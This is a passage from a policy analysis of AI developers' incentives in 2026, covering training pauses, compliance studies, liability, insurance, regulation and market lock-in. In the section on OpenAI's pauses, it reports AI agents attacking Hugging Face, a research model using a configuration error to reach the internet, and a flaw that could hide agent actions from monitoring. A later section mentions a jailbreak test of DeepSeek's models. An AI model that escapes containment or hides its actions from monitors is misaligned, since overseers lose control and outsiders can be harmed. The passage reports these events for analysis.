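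| Anthropic's pause rule, 2023 | Partly | Yes, except in an emergency | A great deal, if safeguards fall behind | Partly |
| Anthropic's pause rule since version 3.0 | Partly | Only if Anthropic has a significant lead | Little in a close race | Partly, through risk reports |

All five do badly on the last test, because the company that made each promise can change it. Under the earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the board had to approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't need the Trust's consent.

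Readers should also check which document contains a promise. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy that it treats as the real one. The state can hold the company to the framework, but the promises people remember may be in the scaling policy.

### What the compliance studies measured

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring guide based on the commitments to grade each company on public evidence that it kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On model weight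 security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and her co-authors scored what companies had disclosed, so a zero for security may mean that a company protects its weights well but says nothing about it. The study can't distinguish such a company from one that broke its promise. It also provides little evidence of how companies behave under competitive pressure, because most of the commitments don't require them to delay or cancel anything.

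Companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below a threshold, but each company chose its own thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the summit. Its 65 criteria, based on risk management in older dangerous industries, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Few companies had said which capabilities would make them pause development.

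These scores measure what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them. A company could score well and ignore its framework, or have good practices that it never wrote down. Karnofsky would object to the standard, since he thinks AI risk management can't yet look like that of a mature industry. Stelling and several of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes stricter risk management. Still, the missing conditions for a pause are a weakness even by Karnofsky's standard, because a company can't learn whether a rule works if it has never said when the rule applies.

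### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The training pauses of 2026 are better evidence than written frameworks, because the developers gave something up. For each pause, it helps to know what stopped, what continued and what rivals did in the meantime.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research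 and product work continued, and OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had happened, so rivals who didn't know about it couldn't have slowed down in response. At least one rival kept launching models that month, as SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.6 on August 12.

The September pause was broader but shorter. After a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

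Reports differ on the date of the incident that triggered OpenAI's 11-day pause in training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, while an earlier Press Trust of India report gives September 20. September 20 fits the length of the pause much better. If the incident had happened on September 2, OpenAI would have kept training for 18 days afterward, so an investigator should ask for the company's logs.

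Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on the third day and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. In the same 11 days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. A training pause mainly delays future models, and even that delay is hard to see here, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed.

The pause did produce security work. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and cut off internet access for frontier training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers have since published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can check that finding.

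They can't yet check most of the others. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also announced the restart only on October 23, so for three weeks a rival who relied on its public statements could have thought it was still paused.

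### Two readings of Anthropic's delay

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company but didn't promise to slow down alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) described this as agreeing to be watched rather than to slow down. By November the company had gone further, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

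During the delay, Anthropic kept selling its existing models and, on November 9, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about a month. Anthropic's rivals had probably trained these models before they heard of the delay, so the releases don't show that they ignored Anthropic's example.

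On a favorable reading, Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage in a close race. If it leads its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks is half of that lead. It also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work, mostly from teams that make models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others will follow, including senior technical leaders. That is about 2% of the workforce, but probably a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

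The unfavorable reading is that outsiders can't check the schedule. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough, as Tech Trenches objects. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. This is possible, since large projects often run late.

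The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay. In it, Anthropic told investors on October 26 that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits. The prospectus is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive, because model weights are among its most valuable property and a developer that cared nothing about outsiders might also wait to protect them. The November essay adds alignment as a reason, which is closer to the public interest but harder to check.

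A six-week delay to the start of training may also cost Anthropic less than it first appears. The release need not slip by six weeks, because Anthropic could use more chips or shorten later stages. It could also use the idle chips to serve customers or improve existing models. The delay would be expensive if the chips sat unused or the next model reached customers six weeks late.

An evaluator inside Anthropic could settle much of this by examining the dated training plans, whether the chips and data were ready in November, and how the company used the chips instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and the company probably decided on the delay during that period. But METR's published findings concern the pace of progress, and Anthropic redacted most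 of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi adds that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that developers promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Some redactions may therefore be legitimate, but readers still can't see the schedule to verify it.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one sets a specific period and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the company decides which projects are exempt and which models advance the frontier and so fall under the rule. It calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. It hasn't promised to publish a log of how staff use a new model during the wait, so outsiders probably wouldn't see a breach.

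The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, the work they do during the wait would take about 11.7 days with the new model, so they would lose about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 days. Because these losses are small, Anthropic has little reason to break its promise, but its rivals also have little reason to slow down in response to it.

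A 14-day wait would delay research more if AI began to improve itself much faster. If a new model made research five times as fast, the wait would set it back by more than 11 days. People would most need the time to study the model then, but Anthropic would also have the most to gain by changing the rule.

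## How to check whether law and government make developers bear the cost of harm

A developer can't change the law on its own the way it can change its own promises. Courts and governments can make it pay for harm to outsiders, which customers and investors have little reason to consider. How much this changes its behaviour depends on how much it might have to pay, how likely that is, and whether its rivals face the same cost.

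### Why a company can pay too little for a disaster

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would gain from every safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, but no company can pay more than it has.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the firm's is at most $1 billion, because it can lose only its own value. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off and the firm $2 billion worse off. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the disaster would already cost the firm everything. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

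A firm worth $1,000 billion would bear the whole expected loss, so it would buy the safeguard. Anthropic was worth more than that in November 2026, so its owners have a great deal to lose. Victims of a disaster might still collect far less than the company's value, because it held only about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and much of its value reflected investors' hopes of future profits. A smaller rival with a similar model could do as much damage with much less to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains the poorest developers least.

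### Three proposed remedies

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes several legal changes, including *strict liability*, which American courts already apply to blasting with explosives. A victim normally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a new technology and most of the evidence is inside the company. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it also has to consider whether to release a system that no known precaution makes safe.

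Choi and colleagues found that strict liability can make developers wait too long, because developers pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Strict liability also does nothing about bankruptcy, so the firm in the example would still expect to lose only $1 billion.

Weil's second proposal is punitive damages for near misses, meaning small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Courts would charge the developer for the risk it took while it can still pay. Suppose the fault in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident instead, with $0.1 billion in damage. If a court added $45 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the firm's expected bill would rise by $9 billion, the same amount that the first calculation left out.

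To set that sum, however, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The award would also be 450 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. Such a penalty would also give developers a strong reason to hide their near misses. The break-ins during tests in 2026 are the sort of event Weil has in mind, and Google's took four months to become public even without the penalty.

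The third remedy is compulsory insurance. A legislature could forbid developers to release a powerful model without insurance for, say, $500 billion of harm. This only works if insurers will sell such cover. Victims could then collect from the insurer, and the premium would make the developer pay for the risk before any harm occurred.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the suits that test these ideas are against OpenAI, and some come from users or their families. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, and OpenAI replied that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many such cases are now part of a single California proceeding.

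Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she could stop taking her medication over 25 days. Her parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit that users can't override, but give medical guidance less force, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If they are right, OpenAI may have built its firmest safeguards where it faced the best-funded plaintiffs. But it may also have treated the two differently because more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and they would lose much more from a ban on medical advice than from a ban on copying novels. OpenAI hadn't yet answered the suit in court when it was reported.

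Other plaintiffs never used the product, so their cases show whether courts will make a developer pay for harm to third parties. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but didn't tell the police, and the attacker opened another. Seven families sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September, according to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The newer suits allege that executives responsible for OpenAI's public image overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

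OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that a Canadian court would be a better place to hear them. Moving them there could greatly reduce what OpenAI pays if it loses, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 a person. The suits' legal theory also poses a safety risk, because a developer that is liable for reviewing a dangerous conversation and doing nothing could avoid liability by reviewing fewer conversations. A court could prevent this by asking what a careful developer would have looked for.

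Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. The states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT was safe. To win on this ground, they generally don't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that the company created a false impression of safety. Breaking that pledge cost OpenAI little in 2024, but it could now become expensive. However, this kind of suit can also lead developers to promise less about safety, so that they can't be accused of deception.

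The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values. Iowa has added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. These demands go well beyond what customers would ask for, though courts may not grant them.

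None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Two other cases ended without a ruling on the conduct at issue. Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit over a teenager's suicide, after a federal judge had let the family pursue a claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that in May a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late over OpenAI's turn towards profit. A journalist who reports that a developer "won" should say whether the court ruled on its conduct or only found that the plaintiff sued too late.

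The best guide to the possible cost is Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is more than four months of OpenAI's sales, which is enough to matter to any board. But many of the states had sued Meta in October 2023, almost three years before it settled. GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, was removed from OpenAI's consumer app the day after her death. Managers who expect to sell a model for six months may give little weight to a payment due three years later.

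### How an insurer could reward safety

An insurer can charge a developer for risk long before a court awards damages. Suppose a developer must insure against $500 billion of harm, and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing that much. An insurer must charge at least $5 billion a year to break even. If an audit convinces the insurer that new safeguards have halved the risk, it can cut the premium by $2.5 billion, so the developer would be willing to spend $1 billion a year on them. Without insurance, a firm worth $100 billion wouldn't buy the safeguards, because it can't lose more than it is worth and halving the risk would save it only $0.5 billion a year on average.

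Insurance rewards safety only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. If it can't, it has to charge both the same, and insurance can make matters worse because an insured developer no longer pays for its own accidents. Insurers that compete for customers also have a reason to ask few difficult questions. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) describe similar market pressures that limit how much insurers improve their clients' computer security. Cybersecurity insurers can learn from thousands of past claims, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

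Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion doesn't reward a developer for being careful, since it removes cover from everyone. It may still make business customers choose models more cautiously, because they would have to pay for a model's mistakes themselves.

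A few companies do sell insurance for AI. In 2025 Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular audits. These policies come closest to the theory, but they mostly protect businesses that use AI from ordinary errors, which buyers already have a reason to insure against.

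The developers themselves appear to have little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 2% of Meta's settlement. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe may be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. The disaster in the first example would use up the capital of all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Aon, an insurance broker, put that capital at about $715 billion at the end of 2024.

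Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator can therefore lose money if another is careless. The insurers also inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

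Developers could share the cost of a disaster in the same way, but six of them would each have to pay about $167 billion to cover $1,000 billion. The nuclear law also limits the industry's liability to the $16 billion in the pool, so others would bear any cost above that. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion. And no operator can start a reactor without a licence, so insurance isn't the main reason that reactors are safe.

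The maximum payment and exclusions in a developer's existing insurance policies show an investor which risks the insurer was willing to take. A premium that rose after an incident, or fell after an audit, would be good evidence that the insurer was rewarding safety. If the premium never changed, that would suggest the insurer wasn't checking how safe the developer was.

### A check for any rule

A rule can require careful conduct directly instead of waiting for harm. Four questions help to show whether it changes a developer's incentives:

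1. Does it cover all the developer's rivals?
2. Does anyone verify compliance?
3. Is the likely penalty large beside the gain from breaking the rule?
4. Who shaped it?

For the third question, the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $81 billion could gain $1 billion by launching a model before finishing a required risk assessment. The largest European fine would be about $2.4 billion. If the chance of that fine were one in four, the company would expect to pay $0.6 billion and would still gain by breaking the rule. The chance would have to be above 41% to deter it. Under California's SB 53, even if a fine were certain, it would be at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the gain.

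| Question | European Union rules | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover all rivals? | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Developers that train the largest models, though the state may struggle to reach foreign ones | Six companies |
| Does anyone verify compliance? | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | The state receives reports but requires no outside audit | An outside auditor, whose findings can stay private |
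| How large is the penalty? | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million a violation | None |
| Who shaped it? | Legislators, then independent experts who consulted developers | State legislators, with Anthropic's support | The White House and the companies it covers |

The European rules do best, mainly because the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing a market of 450 million people would hurt a developer more than the fine. But the Commission's enforcement powers are new, so we can only guess how likely a penalty is. Rivals also haven't all made the same commitments under the voluntary code that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the law, but it can choose another way to show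 that it does.

California came close to a stronger law in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required annual outside audits, and a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

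Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation. Anyone comparing state laws should check whether each one requires an auditor and what the auditor must examine. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own safety plan, a developer with a weak plan can pass easily. An audit is more useful if the auditor also judges the plan, and more useful still if a bad result delays the release.

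Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The December 31 deadline for hiring auditors will be an early test of whether the companies take the accord seriously.

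In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from getting ahead. It could still lower the risk if audits led to more safety work. But even if every developer devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54% in a race, compared with 4% under a common limit on research. The accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests. A company that falsely said in public that it had an independent auditor could face the sort of deception claim that the states have brought against OpenAI.

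### When the government is the customer

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can reward or punish a developer for its safeguards faster than a regulator can. The clearest case so far is the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the department's classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

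Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, and the department's staff had 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, deciding that a law on sabotage by an adversary didn't apply to a supplier that enforces its contract in good faith. The judge also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about the use of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

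On September 25, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

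Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

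Like any customer, the department wanted a product that reliably follows instructions. Anthropic's limits would protect people who weren't party to the contract, such as Americans under surveillance. If the ruling stands, a developer that trains such limits into its models risks losing a powerful customer, which it can avoid by selling a version without them. The government's defenders can fairly reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools.

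The direct cost to Anthropic was small, since at its October rate the company earned more than $200 million in a day. Anthropic could lose more in sales to contractors, who face legal risk if they rely on Claude for government work. An investor could measure this loss by comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work.

### The argument from China

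Opponents of safety rules often say the rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers raced ahead. The argument holds only if the rule would delay American developers, Chinese developers would not slow down as well, and the delay would do more harm than the rule prevents.

Many rules would do little to slow developers down. A report on a model's tests, for example, takes staff time but hardly delays the next model. If American developers lead Chinese developers by about four months, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, a two-week audit would use up about an eighth of that lead, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three quarters. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against limits on speed than against audits.

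The evidence on Chinese developers' safety work is mixed but mostly unfavorable. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A test by a neutral body would be more convincing, since the testers worked for a government that competes with China, but the difference is very large.

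DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* that same month, so its silence about V3.2 in December doesn't prove that it never tests. It also signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, along with 16 other Chinese companies. Since 2023, China's government has required a security assessment before companies offer chatbots to the public, though officials look mainly for banned content. America's xAI and France's Mistral got the same F as DeepSeek from the Future of Life Institute, so poor practice isn't limited to China.

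DeepSeek's silence may strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, but Transformer points out that it also strengthens the case for restricting China's supply of chips. Chip restrictions would slow China without lowering anyone's safety standards. A politician who cites China only when opposing safety rules should have to explain why these restrictions wouldn't be better.

### Who gains from safety rules

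AI developers spend heavily to influence the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company helped pass the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

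David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry, or part of one, gets rules that serve its own interests. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, a reply to Sacks, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. The article also cites the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company makes the problem look manageable by continuing to build AI.

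A company can sincerely support a rule and still gain from it, so sincerity doesn't answer the charge. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported for profit. The rule should be judged by how it affects competitors. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.02% of annual sales for a company the size of OpenAI but half the annual sales of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Requiring the audit of both could protect the larger company from competition by the smaller one.

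SB 53 largely avoids this problem because a company that can afford a training run that reaches its computing threshold can also afford a report. Such a run costs about $140 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips cost $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their top speed.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is also evidence against the charge that safety rules protect the largest companies as a group. A rule can still favour one large company over the others. Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply, while its rivals may have had to change more. A legislator can check for this by asking what a rule's supporters would have to change. By that test, Amodei's later proposal to let the government block dangerous models is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it could stop Anthropic's own releases.

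## How to measure lock-in

A choice is locked in when it becomes too difficult or expensive to reverse. Lock-in can keep a legislature from repealing a bad law or a customer from leaving a careless developer. Critics often claim that AI development is already locked in to dangerous choices. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to prove claims of lock-in, mostly using typewriters, reactors and railways as examples.

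### How chance can decide a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains the model with a numerical example. Half of adopters initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption adds 0.1 to that technology's value for later adopters. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose the technology worth more to them, and keep it.

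At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin. This ends when either technology leads by more than 20. For example, if A has 50 adopters and B has 29, a person who prefers B would get 12.9 from B but 13 from A, so they choose A. Everyone who comes later does the same, and A's lead keeps growing.

It takes 441 arrivals on average to reach this point, and each technology is equally likely to win. The winner depends on the order in which people happen to arrive, so nobody could predict it from their tastes. A technology that gets 10 adopters ahead by luck goes on to win 74% of the time.

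A government could keep B in use by paying people to adopt it, but the subsidy needed rises with A's lead. When A is 21 ahead, slightly more than 0.1 a person is enough to win back those who prefer B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy must be more than 8. Above 12, it would attract even the people who prefer A and could lock the market in to B instead. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, makes the same point about road and rail, that a small subsidy won't revive the one that has fallen behind and a large one can drive out the leader.

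Lock-in does no obvious harm here, because half the people get their favourite whichever technology wins. Arthur also considers a case where everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31.

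The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could prevent this by selling B below cost to the first adopters and charging more later to recover the loss. This works only if the company foresees how good B will become and can collect enough of the later benefit.

### What counts as proof

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David wrote about in 1985. Its layout was designed partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon disappeared. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, so new typists had a reason to learn QWERTY too. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never gained more than a small following, although experiments seemed to show it was much better.

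Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that nobody had shown that the QWERTY keyboard did any real harm. They found the experiments favoring Dvorak dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to pay for retraining typists. Puffert accepts that switching wouldn't be worth the cost, but he still thinks history left us with a somewhat worse keyboard, and he cites an ergonomics expert who puts the difference at about 10%.

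Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear power describes a more expensive choice. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Engineers adapted the design from nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, governments cared more about showing quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with light-water reactors that they remained the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan gives scientific reasons to think that other designs could have been better with the same amount of development, but nobody can be sure because they never got it.

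These disputes suggest three things that anyone who claims harmful lock-in should show:

1. **A better alternative**, with an estimate of how much better it is.
2. **A cost of switching**, including who would have to pay it.
3. **A cause in early events**, or in conditions that have since changed. Otherwise people may keep the old choice simply because they still prefer it.

Britain's small coal wagons come close to passing all three. According to research by the historian Peter Scott, described by Puffert, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and nineteenth-century rules forced railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons were replaced. Larger wagons had been possible for decades, but Britain could not switch to them until the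 government took ownership of both industries after the Second World War.

### Which model is in front

Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead among AI models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of seven weeks in first place. This is strong evidence that no model has an unassailable lead in ability. It is weaker evidence about customer lock-in, because customers may stay with a model after another overtakes it.

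Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on a model and a rival's new model would do the same work for 20% less. Over seven weeks the business would save about $27,000. If rewriting and retesting its software costs $50,000, switching pays only if the price advantage lasts more than 13 weeks. When the lead changes often, customers can therefore have a reason to stay with their current supplier, because they expect it to catch up.

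The available evidence suggests that many businesses could leave their AI developer fairly easily. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use as competing models improve. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell other developers' models, so a customer can change models without changing cloud companies. The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) claims that several models do most business work equally well, so businesses choose the cheapest.

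Customers who can switch providers don't always do so. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, but many of those customers may have moved from an older Claude model rather than from a competitor. Consumers seem to switch less, since most users in Zou's survey mainly used ChatGPT even though many people ranked Claude higher for trust. A better test would follow the same customers through several changes in which company leads and record how much of their spending moved to the new leader each time.

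Switching could also become harder. The Observer article says Anthropic is responding to cheaper rivals by selling applications, agents, tools to manage those agents, and engineers to install them. A company that has built its accounts department around one developer's agents has much more to replace than one that only sends questions to a model. An investor can check this by asking customers how long a full replacement would take and whether they have tried one.

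Lock-in here would protect both careful and careless leading developers. If customers can't easily leave, a developer can spend two more months on testing without losing them, but it can also ignore their complaints. Easy switching weakens the race, as in Gan's model, but it also does more short-term harm to a developer that falls behind. At present, customers can punish a developer for unsafe practices they notice, and just as easily for a delay.

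### Computing contracts

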